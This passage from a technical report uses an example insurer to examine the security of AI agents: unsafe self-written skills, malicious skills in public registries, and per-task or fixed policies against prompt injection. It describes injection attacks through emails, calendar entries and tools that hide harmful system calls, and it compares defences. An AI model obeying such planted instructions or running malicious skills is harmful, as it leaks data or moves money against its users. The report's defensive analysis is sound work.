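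Mao and colleagues tested the safeguard only on OpenClaw, with two of the skill-writing methods. The table shows results for the new session. SafeEvolve-UP is a variant that tries each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks before accepting it. SecureClaw is a separate tool that checks an OpenClaw installation against fixed security rules.

| Safeguard | Tasks that loaded an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
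|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm by about four-fifths, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The variant recovered most of that loss. Each row covers 150 runs. SafeEvolve had only one fewer harmful run than SecureClaw (6 against 7), while SecureClaw completed 90 tasks to SafeEvolve's 61. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that the agent loaded far fewer unsafe skills, which would matter if the insurer later moved the library to an agent with weaker protection.

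Neither SafeEvolve nor its variant did much to stop the agent from carrying out the malicious tasks themselves. The agent still achieved the harmful goal in 66% of them, compared with 70% without a safeguard.

### Whether dangerous tools stay in the library

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a June 2026 survey by Lin, Deng and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that once a dangerous tool has entered an agent's library and proved useful, it persists in all later versions of the agent. The survey calls this an "irreversible capability ratchet". This is plausible because these agents keep whatever helps them finish tasks, and finished tasks are easier to count than harm. In the survey's case study of Hermes, all 40 harmful payloads persisted, even though Hermes has a security scanner.

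The accumulation of unsafe skills can be reversed, as SafeEvolve shows by retiring skills after they cause harm. When Mao and colleagues switched retirement off, the share of tasks that loaded an unsafe skill rose from 8.7% to 17.3%, but the share of tasks completed also rose, from 40.7% to 60.7%. Retirement evidently removes useful skills along with unsafe ones, so an organisation that cares mainly about output has a reason to leave it off.

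They also ran a version of SafeEvolve that judged skills only by usefulness, which tests the claim more directly. If Lin and colleagues are right, this version should keep skills that are useful but dangerous. The share of tasks that loaded an unsafe skill did stay high, at 30.7%, but the share of tasks where harm occurred fell from 21.3% to 8.0%, so the skills that survived did less damage than the claim would suggest.

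Dangerous tools are therefore most likely to stay in use where nobody traces harm to them. For example, if the insurer's "appeal summary" skill leaves out one kind of medical evidence, nobody may connect the resulting harm to the skill.

Copies also keep material that has been deleted from the original. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found that passwords and access keys developers had removed from 107 original code repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies. If the insurer deletes a bad skill from its shared library, it also has to find the copies employees have made.

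### What is in the public registries

Employees can find skills in public registries. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that people have published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. Several groups have estimated what share of skills are dangerous, and their estimates range from more than a quarter to less than one in 500.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest. The two teams share members and collected skills from the same two registries about a month apart. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven registries. Snyk, a security firm, scanned ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET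 Warns* (2026) reports a count by ESET, another security firm. Chen and colleagues looked only for skills that expose passwords and other credentials.

| Study | Skills checked | Weak or suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% | No separate count |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 13.4% | 1.91% |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 | 2.6% | 0.49% |
| ESET's count | About 900,000 | 2.8% | 0.33% |
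| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 0.4% | 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% | 0.16% |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. The 26.1% covers every skill with at least one "vulnerability", a word that Liu, Wang and colleagues use for deliberately harmful code, careless code and patterns that might enable harm. A skill can count as vulnerable because it doesn't specify which version of a library to use. Among skills for security testing, 67.4% were counted as vulnerable, partly because their legitimate work resembles an attack. The team collected 42,447 skills but dropped duplicates, very short files and skills whose source had disappeared, so the 26.1% is a share of the remaining 31,132.

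The other large difference is between flagging a skill and confirming that it is malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues narrowed down their 98,380 skills in stages:

1. Software searched the text and code for suspicious patterns and flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each flagged skill in a closed environment, where 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers examined those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

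Only about one in 27 flagged skills was malicious. The earlier study, using automated detection, had found patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent" in 5.2% of its skills, more than 30 times the share that the later study confirmed as malicious. But the 157 confirmed cases are a minimum, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that the software had not flagged.

The share of skills that are malicious can also change quickly. One actor was behind 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

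Some companies publish counts that are hard to turn into rates. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), from May, lists 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and another registry, Skills.sh, with many false alarms removed. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported a smaller number in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. The two counts cover different skills, so the smaller number doesn't show that the registries became safer. JFrog, Snyk and ESET sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about malicious skills.

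An insurer needs to know both how many skills are malicious and how many have a weakness. Suppose its employees install 200 skills picked at random from a registry where 0.27% are malicious and 26.1% have a weakness. There is a 42% chance that at least one of the 200 is malicious, and about 52 will have a weakness. Employees don't choose at random, and popular skills may be better or worse than average, but searching only for malicious skills would still leave most of the weak ones in place.

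A skill with no malicious intent and no flaws can still be a poor choice. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues that researchers should measure a skill's intent separately from what it can do. A well-written skill that can read every file on a computer may be fine on a hobbyist's laptop but unacceptable on a machine that stores patients' medical records.

The exact version of a skill matters too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes an August 2026 case in which harmful code was later added to copied skills.

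### Who looks after the skill format

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic transferred the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Agentic AI Foundation now holds the standard's name, logo, code repositories and web domain. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals. Jones writes in *Agent Skills* that a technical steering committee with members from several companies will guide it.

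The transfer matters to reviewers mainly because it may lead to numbered releases of the specification and security guidance for people who write and install skills. Anthropic has proposed both, but neither is settled. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) notes that the specification has had no version number so far. An approval therefore can't state which version of the format a skill follows, and a later change to the format could alter how an agent treats an unchanged skill. The proposals concern the format, so the insurer must still decide for itself which skills to allow.

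### Rules for admitting a skill

The simplest rule is to let agents save skills freely and use them at once. This takes no staff time and gives the agent the full benefit of its experience, but all 21 combinations that Mao and colleagues tested under this rule produced unsafe skills. SafeEvolve makes the rule safer, though an AI judge still rated 18.8% of the skills written with SafeEvolve as unsafe. If SafeEvolve can't repair a risky skill, it normally admits the original. The insurer could change SafeEvolve to hold such skills for a person to review.

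A stricter rule is to hold every new skill as *pending*, so the agent can write it but the software won't load it until a person approves it. An unsafe skill then loads only if the reviewer misses the problem. The same rule can apply to installed skills. Techzine describes a JFrog product that scans skills before they reach an employee's computer and can block them, although a scan is weaker evidence than a review.

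An agent can't use its saved skills while they wait for review, so it may complete fewer tasks. According to the second AI judge, OpenClaw completed 24% of the new session's tasks without saved skills and 68% with skills from a method called AutoSkill. Review also takes staff time. If the insurer's agents save 60 skills a month and each takes 20 minutes to review, staff would spend 20 hours a month reviewing them.

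The insurer could instead let each agent use its own skills and require a review only before other employees or agents can use them. If staff want to share 6 of the 60 skills, the reviews take two hours. The review prevents one bad skill from spreading through the company, and the reviewer can examine a record of the agent's real runs. But these reviews wouldn't have prevented any of the harm in Mao and colleagues' experiment, where the agents never shared skills and each was harmed by its own library.

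A different approach separates what an agent learns from what it is allowed to do. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots that need a certificate to operate. In the paper's example, a robot learns from a week of attempts that it should grip a glass cup with 25 newtons of force. A fixed rule derives this fact from the robot's log and stores it in a table with links to the attempts it came from. The planning software can read the table but can't change it.

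The digest that identifies the certified robot excludes the table, so the robot can learn without a new certificate. An auditor who compares digests will therefore see no change even though the robot now grips harder, and has to inspect the table as well. An insurer that copied this design could let an agent record that a certain clinic sends its charts as scans, but should not let it record a BMI threshold, which decides who gets the drug.

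The insurer could set different rules depending on what a skill can do. An agent could use a new skill at once if the skill can only read files and draft text for a person to check. Any skill that can send data, change records or decide a request would stay pending until someone approves it. Both kinds would need a review before being shared. "Appeal summary" could then run from the first day, as long as an employee reads each summary alongside the appeal. If someone later extends the skill to also send the patient a decision letter, the new version would have to wait for approval.

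## Fixed policies compared with policies written for each task

A policy sets what an agent may do while it works on a task, and other software enforces it. Rules for admitting skills don't cover this. An insurer can review and freeze a policy like any other artifact. But the case for writing a new one for each task is stronger for policies than for most programs, because a general-purpose agent has no single purpose for the policy to fit.

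Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, illustrate the problem with fixed policies using an agent that can call a tool named send_money. If the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, it has to make a payment. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, it should make no payments, but a thief's email could contain instructions that trick it into sending money, an attack known as *prompt injection*. A fixed policy that allows payments leaves the user open to theft during the summary, and one that forbids them makes the refund impossible.

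### A new policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, proposed a way out called Conseca. It works in four steps:

1. The user makes a request, such as to read the unread work emails and answer the urgent ones.
2. A model receives the request, the documentation of the agent's tools, some sample policies and the *trusted context*. This is information that the developers believe an attacker can't alter, such as the user's name, the date and a list of email addresses. The model doesn't see the emails.
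3. The model writes a policy for this request. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, with which inputs, and why.
4. The agent starts work, and ordinary code compares each action it proposes with the policy. If the code refuses an action, the agent gets the stated reason and can try something else.

A planted instruction can still mislead the agent. But it can't reach the model that writes the policy, and the code that enforces the policy doesn't interpret text.

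Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a list of them. They also planted an email with instructions for the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems to an employee.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Stopped inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
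| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

With Conseca, the agent could forward the messages only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

The two fixed policies are extremes, and a security specialist would write something in between. The test also used a single planted email and a model that is now old. However, allowing email only to company addresses, an obvious compromise, would have failed here because the planted email named a company address.

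### Policies that take earlier steps into account

Conseca checks each action separately, which isn't enough for the refund. The model writes the policy before the sender and amount of the original payment are available. The policy can allow payments in general, but then a hijacked agent could send any amount to anyone.

Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues presented in October 2026, adds *stateful* policies, under which what the agent may do next depends on what it has already done and seen. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to read the list of transactions first. It then allows a payment only to someone in last week's transactions, and only for the amount that person sent. The model still writes these conditions before the agent reads anything, and the enforcement software fills in the names and amounts later.

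Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", don't reveal the task in advance. In this case, the first policy allows the agent only to fetch the list, and the software then has the model write a second policy from the list's contents. This is reasonable if only the user can edit the list, because an attacker who could edit it could influence what the second policy allows.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on AgentDojo, which has 97 mostly short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer ones. For comparison, they had a model write a simple list of allowed tools for each task. To measure security, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any series of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal.

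| Test | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83% to 87% | 93% to 95% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32% | 65% |

The gap is wider on Toolathlon because its attacks misuse tools that the task needs. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of a text. If the user asks the agent to send Alice a summary of a document, the policy can fix the recipient, but a hijacked agent can still write a false summary.

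With Sapien, the agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy. The added time was a larger drawback. A Toolathlon task took 679 seconds on average instead of 548, and 148 of the 679 were spent writing the policy.

These results are good evidence for stateful policies, but weaker evidence for writing a new policy for each task. Sapien and the list of tools were both written anew for each task, so the test didn't include a fixed policy. A fixed policy can be stateful too. For example, an insurer could permanently require that every refund match an earlier payment in recipient and amount, and a person could review that rule once.

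### A model that judges each action

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, November 2026) moves further from freezing and uses no policy written for the task. It protects coding agents by checking *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open or delete a file. This exposes harm that a tool's name conceals. In one of the paper's attacks, a tool presented as a check on a code change also deletes a system file that stores passwords. Under a policy for tool calls, this would look like only a harmless check.

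When no stored rule covers a system call, a model receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason and the system call. It judges whether the system call is safe and whether the task needs it. The model should refuse any unsafe call, and the less clearly the task needs a call, the surer the model must be that the call is safe.

Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks and measured how many of 85 programming tasks the agent solved when nobody attacked it. They compared their system with a static version that had the same 60 fixed permissions but refused everything else instead of asking a model. They also tested AgentSpec, a set of hand-written rules that block suspicious commands.

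| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Hand-written rules (AgentSpec) | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Fixed permissions, everything else refused | 0% | 8.2% |
| Fixed permissions, with a model for the rest | 10.6% | 72.9% |

The third row understates how well a fixed policy can work. The 60 permissions cover what almost every program does, such as loading shared libraries, but they don't let the agent change the code it is supposed to fix. Anyone writing a fixed policy for programming would allow such changes.

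AgentSpec is a fairer comparison, because its rules were meant to work without a model's judgement. They were also tuned to the collection of attacks on which Joos and Pradel based their own. Yet they missed 89% of the attacks hidden in tools and blocked about a quarter of harmless tool calls, partly because one rule blocked any use of Python. Translating the rules for a different kind of agent may have caused some of these errors.

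Joos and Pradel accept that a static policy may be enough for tasks with a known, fixed pattern. Much of an insurer's work fits that description better than programming does. Their argument is about open-ended tasks, where whether an action is right depends on the task. Adding a line to a user's start-up file is necessary if the task is to change the settings in that file, but suspicious if the task is to update a project's description.

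### Policies written during development

The choice between allowing and forbidding payments arises only if the policy ignores the purpose of the request. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, describe a fixed policy that takes the purpose into account. Their system, CSAgent, does most of the work before anyone uses the agent:

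1. A model reads the documentation or source code of an application and lists its functions, such as deleting a file.
2. For each function that could do harm, the model predicts why a user might want it.
3. It writes separate rules for each purpose. To clear out temporary files, the agent may delete only old files in temporary folders. To delete a particular file, the user must have named it, and the system must not depend on it.
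4. Developers review the rules, correct them and ship them with the application.

When a user makes a request, a model picks the purpose from the list and extracts details such as the recipient of a message. Ordinary code then applies the stored rules. If no purpose fits, the system asks the user or has the agent plan again.

Gong and colleagues compared CSAgent with their own version of a system that writes and checks a policy before each action. On AgentDojo, 2.0% of attacks succeeded with CSAgent, 4.8% with the other system and 47.2% without protection. CSAgent increased running time by 48% and the other system by 104%. Both protections also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed under attack, from 54% without protection to 35% with CSAgent and 33% with the other system. Part of this drop came from the test, which ended a task at the first refusal, when a real user could have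 stepped in.

CSAgent's rules also came from a stronger model than the one that ran during the tasks. Gong and colleagues count this as a benefit of writing policies early, since nobody is waiting for the result. But it means the test doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

In two other tests, CSAgent let through 0.1% and 1.2% of attacks at first, and none after one round of corrections. Every user has the same rules, so one correction protects every user, as with any frozen program. But the corrected rules would need to be tested against new attacks before anyone could call them complete.

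Gong and colleagues also had a model write policies for the same functions several times at temperature zero. The policies had an average similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical, and were more alike in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60). Two employees who make the same request could therefore get different limits.

The disagreement with Tiffany and colleagues comes down to whether anyone can list an agent's purposes in advance. This seems feasible for an assistant that helps an insurer's staff with refunds, appeals and address changes, but not for a personal assistant that is supposed to do whatever its owner asks. Even for a known application, the list can be long. The phone apps in Gong and colleagues' tests had about 150 policies each, so a reviewer who spent four minutes on each policy would need ten hours for one app.

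### Errors in policies that nobody reads

A model can make mistakes when it writes a policy. Few people will check for them, because staff don't have time to read a new policy for every request, just as they don't have time to read a new program each time.

In the sample policy that Tsai and Bagdasarian print for the urgent emails, the rule doesn't match its stated reason, which a quick reader might miss. The stated reason is that a recipient must be one of the work users on the email list, but the rule only checks that the address contains "@work.com". It would accept a stranger at that company, and also an address such as eve@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different domain. The rule also requires "urgent" in the subject line, so it would block a reply headed "Server down". Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, perhaps automated ones, to confirm that reasons and rules match.

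Their system can ask the user to approve each policy before the agent starts. Users are unlikely to catch many bad policies this way, because people who reviewed agents' plans in an earlier experiment trusted most of the flawed ones.

Supporters of generated policies have better arguments than pointing to user approval. One is that writing a policy is easier to do safely than carrying out the task. The model that writes the policy works from a short request and reads no untrusted material, while the agent may take dozens of steps and read other people's emails and web pages along the way.

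A loose policy also does harm only if the agent goes wrong. If 5% of policies are too loose to stop a given attack and the attack hijacks the agent in 2% of tasks, both happen in 0.1% of tasks, provided that the two are independent. Independence is plausible for prompt injection, because the attacker can't influence the policy. It isn't plausible for a misunderstanding, because Tiffany and colleagues used the same model to write the policy and run the agent. If that model misreads who should get the refund, the policy may allow the agent to make the same mistake.

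The third reply is that an error in a policy written for one task affects only that task, whereas an error in a frozen policy affects every user until somebody notices it. But a single model tends to repeat its errors across tasks, in policies as well as programs.

In Tiffany and colleagues' tests, policies that were looser than necessary accounted for 16% of the attacks that remained possible on Toolathlon and 2% on AgentDojo. In one case, the model had misspelled an input's name, which left the real input unrestricted. Policies that were too strict were easier to notice because they stopped the work, while a loose policy gives no such sign unless somebody attacks. One strict policy looked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, Sapien refused an action in 20 tasks, and 11 of those tasks failed.

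### Freezing a plan for one task

An artifact can be frozen for as little as one task. In a *plan-then-execute* design, the model writes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside material, and the software then prevents changes to the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes how software can also check the plan against fixed security rules before the first step runs.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, John Doe. The plan is to read today's calendar and then send an email to John Doe's address. If a calendar entry contains a planted instruction to send the schedule to a competitor, the agent can't obey, because the plan has no such step and the recipient is already fixed. But the planted text can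 still change what the email to John Doe contains.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the plan into a program. One model writes the program from the user's request, without access to outside data. When the program needs to interpret text, it calls a second model that has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted sources and applies rules about where those values may go.

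This kind of freezing gives only one of the benefits the insurer gets from freezing its prior-authorisation program, which is that outside data can't rewrite the plan. The plan can still run without review, and a bad plan will be carried out as written. A person could read it first, but that is seldom worth the time for a single task.

The drawback is that the agent can't revise its plan as it works. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that a model can fully plan 91 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in advance. To pay a bill stored in a named file, for example, the agent reads the file and sends the money. They built 60 harder tasks in which the agent has to respond to what it finds, such as an instruction on a shop's checkout page to log in first. CaMeL had done well on AgentDojo, with almost no successful attacks, but its completion rate fell sharply on the new tasks because it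 relies so heavily on its initial plan.

Progent, which generates a policy giving an agent access to tools according to the task and can revise that access along the way, also completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of tools, which makes accurate access rules harder to write. Sapien's small losses on AgentDojo therefore do not show that it would do well on open-ended tasks, although its results on Toolathlon are more encouraging.

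A plan can allow for surprises if the model writes a branch for each one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was only a fallback. The paper reports that the method keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. In the same test, a single attempt solved 28% of the tasks.

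Branches also let outside data regain some influence over what the program does. False information on a web page can't add a step, but it can send the program down a branch that the model wrote for a different situation. If an insurer's plan reads "if the letter is an appeal, forward the file to the legal team", anyone who writes a convincing appeal can get the file forwarded. A reviewer has to ask whether each branch would be acceptable if an attacker chose it.

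### Fixed limits with generated rules inside them

An insurer doesn't have to choose one kind of policy for everything. It can review and freeze the parts that stay the same for every task, and let a model write narrower rules for each request. If *O* is the set of actions that the fixed outer limits allow and *G* is the set that the generated policy allows, the agent may take only the actions in

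O ∩ G.

A mistake in the generated policy can block a legitimate action or fail to block a harmful one, but it can't allow anything outside *O*. This resembles proof-carrying code, in which a fixed checker checks programs that can come from anyone.

Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to do something similar in practice, combining generated policies with rules that experts write by hand and asking the user to confirm risky actions such as unlocking a door. Joos and Pradel's system already divides the work this way. Its fixed permissions settled about 97% of some 28,000 decisions per task, and stored decisions from earlier in the same task settled nearly all the rest, leaving about eight for the model to judge.

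However, the fixed part of that system only grants permissions, and the model can grant more. To set outer limits, the insurer would have to add prohibitions, which the software applies before it consults the model.

Three things need a careful review before the insurer freezes them:

- The enforcement code has to check every action, with no way around it.
- The outer limits have to hold for every purpose. For refunds, they might be at most $500 per payment and $2,000 per day, only to an account from which the patient has paid before.
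- The policy language determines what a generated policy can express, and therefore what software can check before the policy takes effect.

Sapien lets the model write policy conditions as Python functions, which are flexible but hard to check automatically. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language for later versions of Conseca, with comparisons such as "begins with" or "is greater than". If the insurer's language had a comparison for "is an address on this list", the model would not need to search text for "@work.com". A fixed checker could also reject any policy that names an input the tool doesn't have, which would have caught the misspelling in Tiffany and colleagues' test.

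Within these limits, the generated policy for one refund would specify the patient and the exact amount. The policy for an inbox summary would allow no payments. If the model got that policy wrong and an email hijacked the agent, the agent could still pay out up to $2,000 in a day, though only to accounts that patients had used before. An insurer that can't accept that loss could have a person confirm every payment, or keep the payment tool away from any agent that reads incoming mail.

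## When approval should end: expiry, repair and withdrawal

The insurer's January statement lets the prior-authorisation program run until the end of December. But the BMI threshold fell in July, so for half the year the approval covered a program that was wrong. An approval needs an end date in case nobody revisits it, and a list of events that end it sooner or at least prompt another review.

| Event | Example | What it puts in doubt |
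|---|---|---|
| The end date | 31 December arrives | Whether anyone has checked the program recently |
| A failed environment contract | The BMI threshold falls to 27 | Whether the rules are still right |
| A changed dependency or reading model | The provider replaces the chart-reading model | Whether the old test results still apply |
| A new use | Children's requests arrive | Whether the approval covers the case at all |
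| An incident | An appeal exposes a wrong denial | Whether the review found the serious faults |
| A better generator | A new model writes better code | Very little |

The owner of an artifact can't always prevent a change of model, or even choose when it happens. In *For Model Control & Metadata*, an Apple engineer tells developers that an app can't stay on one version of the language model built into Apple's devices. The model changes with operating system updates, so the engineer recommends rerunning evaluations. Skyvern, a company that automates work on websites, has also moved its customers' workflows from before 2026 to a newer model. Skyvern's *Changelog* lists this as an improvement, which it may well be, but anyone who approved such a workflow had tested it with the old model.

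The release of a better model is the weakest reason to end an approval, because it doesn't make forty correct lines of code wrong. The insurer can have the new model write a second program from the same specification, run both programs on last year's charts, and have a person examine every disagreement. If the old program was right in every disagreement, the insurer can keep using it.

The insurer can respond to any of these events in four ways:

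- suspend the program, so that it stops until somebody clears the same version to run again;
- repair it, which produces a new version with a new digest;
- replace it with a newly written program, about which the old review reveals little;
- withdraw the approval, so that nobody may run that version again anywhere.

Suspending the program should be easy and require less authority than restarting it. A needless suspension adds only about an hour of work a day, because the program handles about four requests per working day and a person needs 15 minutes for each. The insurer can therefore let anyone who handles appeals suspend the program, but only the reviewers restart it.

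### How often to review

A program that goes stale silently triggers no alarm, so the insurer also needs scheduled reviews. Suppose that a review costs *R* dollars, that the program goes stale at a rate of λ times a month, and that a stale program does *h* dollars of harm a month. If reviews are *T* months apart, the average cost follows in four steps:

1. Reviews cost R/T per month.
2. The chance that the program goes stale between two reviews is about λT.
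3. On average, this happens halfway through the interval, so the program stays stale for T/2 months and does hT/2 dollars of harm.
4. The expected harm per interval is therefore λT × hT/2. Dividing by T gives λhT/2 per month.

The average monthly cost is about

R/T + λhT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2R / (λh)).

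The figures in this example for the insurer are invented. Ten hours of review at $200 an hour cost $2,000. A relevant change happens about once every ten months, so λ is 0.1. The outdated threshold caused about 20 wrong denials in six months. At $3,000 each, that is $10,000 of harm a month. The best interval between reviews is √(4,000 / 1,000), or two months, and the average cost is $2,000 a month, half for reviews and half for harm.

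Rough figures are enough for the insurer, because reviewing every month or every four months would cost $2,500 a month, only 25% more than the best interval. But the insurer has to count harm to patients. A wrong denial saves it the price of the drug, so an insurer that counted only its own costs would conclude that it hardly ever needs a review.

The formula also relies on three assumptions, one of which is that λT is small. In the example it is 0.2, and an exact calculation gives an interval of about 2.15 months, so the error is minor. With yearly reviews, λT would be 1.2, and the formula would give a cost of about $6,200 a month instead of the true figure of about $4,300.

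Another assumption is that a review always detects staleness. If it does so only half the time, a stale program lasts one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval, and the best interval falls to about five weeks.

The formula also assumes that nothing except a review reveals the problem. If a monitor immediately catches a share *m* of the changes that matter, reviews have to find only the rest, and the best interval becomes

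T = √(2R / (λ(1 − m)h)).

A monitor that catches three-quarters of the changes doubles the interval from two months to four. SkillGuard's detection rate on real skills, just over half, would extend it to about three months. However, a monitor may miss the most harmful changes, such as a change in what a field means, and then the longer interval is a mistake.

If appeals always exposed a stale program within a month, the harm without scheduled reviews would average at most $1,000 a month. Reviewing every two months would also cost $1,000 a month. Scheduled reviews therefore make most sense for failures that would otherwise go unnoticed.

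Some later reviews can check less than the original did. If comparing the program with the current coverage terms takes one hour and reliably shows whether it is out of date, R falls to $200 and the best interval between reviews falls to about 19 days. The total cost falls to about $630 a month.

### Scripts that repair themselves

Some programs need attention much more often than every two months. Suppose the insurer uses a script to enter each approved request on a pharmacy company's website, and the website changes its layout every few weeks. A fixed script would stop after many of those changes. Skyvern's *Asking AI to build scrapers should be easy right?* describes scripts that recover by themselves:

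1. An agent carries out the task once, with a model choosing each step, and software records what it does.
2. A model adds the intention behind each action, such as "Select legal structure: Corporation".
3. Later runs use an ordinary script that controls the browser without a model.
4. If an action fails, the script looks for another element on the page that fits the same intention.
5. If the page now works differently, the script asks a model how to carry out the intention there. At a dead end, such as a website that has closed for the night, a model goes back to the original request and decides what to do.

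Across Skyvern's customers, the average run time fell from 279 seconds to 120, and the average cost per run from 11 cents to 4. The recorded intentions also let reviewers check what each click is for. Skyvern describes the runs as deterministic, but this is true only while the page stays the same. When a task included extracting data, a model still read the page on every run.

Recovery from a failure creates a problem for oversight. According to Skyvern's documentation, by default an agent takes over when the stored code fails, and the software then generates new code for later runs. On an earlier page, Skyvern tells users, "You don't need to handle this yourself." This is convenient, but the next run uses code nobody has read. Browser Use, a similar tool, also has its agents repair a saved script if it breaks.

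A script can gain new code even if it never breaks. Skyvern stores code for each block of a workflow separately and adds branches as runs reach them. If the insurer approved the script after its first run, the approved version might contain no code for handling a rejected form, and a later run that met one would add it.

A repair can also hide a failure that would otherwise have been noticed. Suppose the pharmacy company replaces its "Approve" button with two buttons, "Approve for 6 months" and "Approve for 12 months". A fixed script stops, and an employee has to find out which button the coverage terms require. A model told to "approve this request" may pick one without checking the terms, and the run finishes with no error.

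The insurer can switch this recovery off, but it should check that the setting works. Skyvern's changelog lists a bug, since fixed, that let workflows attempt AI-powered recovery after their owners had disabled it. The insurer could break a copy of the page and confirm that the script stops.

### Repairs that can inherit an approval

A repaired script is a new version, so the January approval doesn't cover it. Reviewing every repair would be the safest course, but the script would then wait for a reviewer after each small change to the website. The insurer could instead let a repair inherit the approval if it meets four conditions:

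- The reviewers described this kind of repair in advance.
- Software other than the repairing model confirms that nothing else in the script has changed.
- The original tests pass, along with a new test of the part that broke.
- The script still sends the same data to the same place with the same permissions.

A new way of finding the same button could meet these conditions. Choosing between 6 and 12 months adds a decision that no reviewer has considered, so it fails them.

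Reading the record back from the pharmacy company's website is a better test than the script's own report of success, which can be wrong. Skyvern has fixed bugs in which the software counted a download as successful when the website had returned an error page, and reported a form field as filled when no value had been selected.

If a repair needs a review, a small change takes much less time to check than a regenerated program. Reading three changed lines and rerunning the tests might take 15 minutes, while a regenerated program could differ anywhere and needs the full ten-hour review. For twelve changes a year, that adds up to 3 hours for small repairs or 120 hours for regenerated programs. Each regeneration could also introduce a fault that the review misses. At the fault and detection rates in the earlier worked example, a reviewed program has a 0.6% chance of being faulty, so the chance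 that at least one of twelve regenerated programs is faulty is about 7%.

Small repairs have drawbacks too. Deleting the single word "not" can reverse a decision. A repair also leaves old faults in place, whereas a full review gives the insurer another chance to find them. And if reviewers approve twelve repairs one at a time, nobody may ever check how the changes work together. To reduce this last risk, the insurer can compare each repaired version with the last fully reviewed version, rather than with the previous repair, and order another full review once the differences become large.

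Agents that updated skills after software releases often rewrote lines that were still correct, so the software that compares versions should reject any repair that changes more than the broken part, even if the tests pass. Models can also fail to make the repair at all. SkillGuard's model failed to fix about a fifth of skills even when told which contract had failed.

### Approving future changes in advance

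Medical device regulators have a more formal way to let an approved product change. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI software, this could mean a new submission each time the manufacturer retrains its model. A 2022 law lets the FDA authorise some future changes when it authorises the device, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

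A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. It also states whether a person or software will make each one, how often, and whether every device will get it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps test data separate from training data.
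- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

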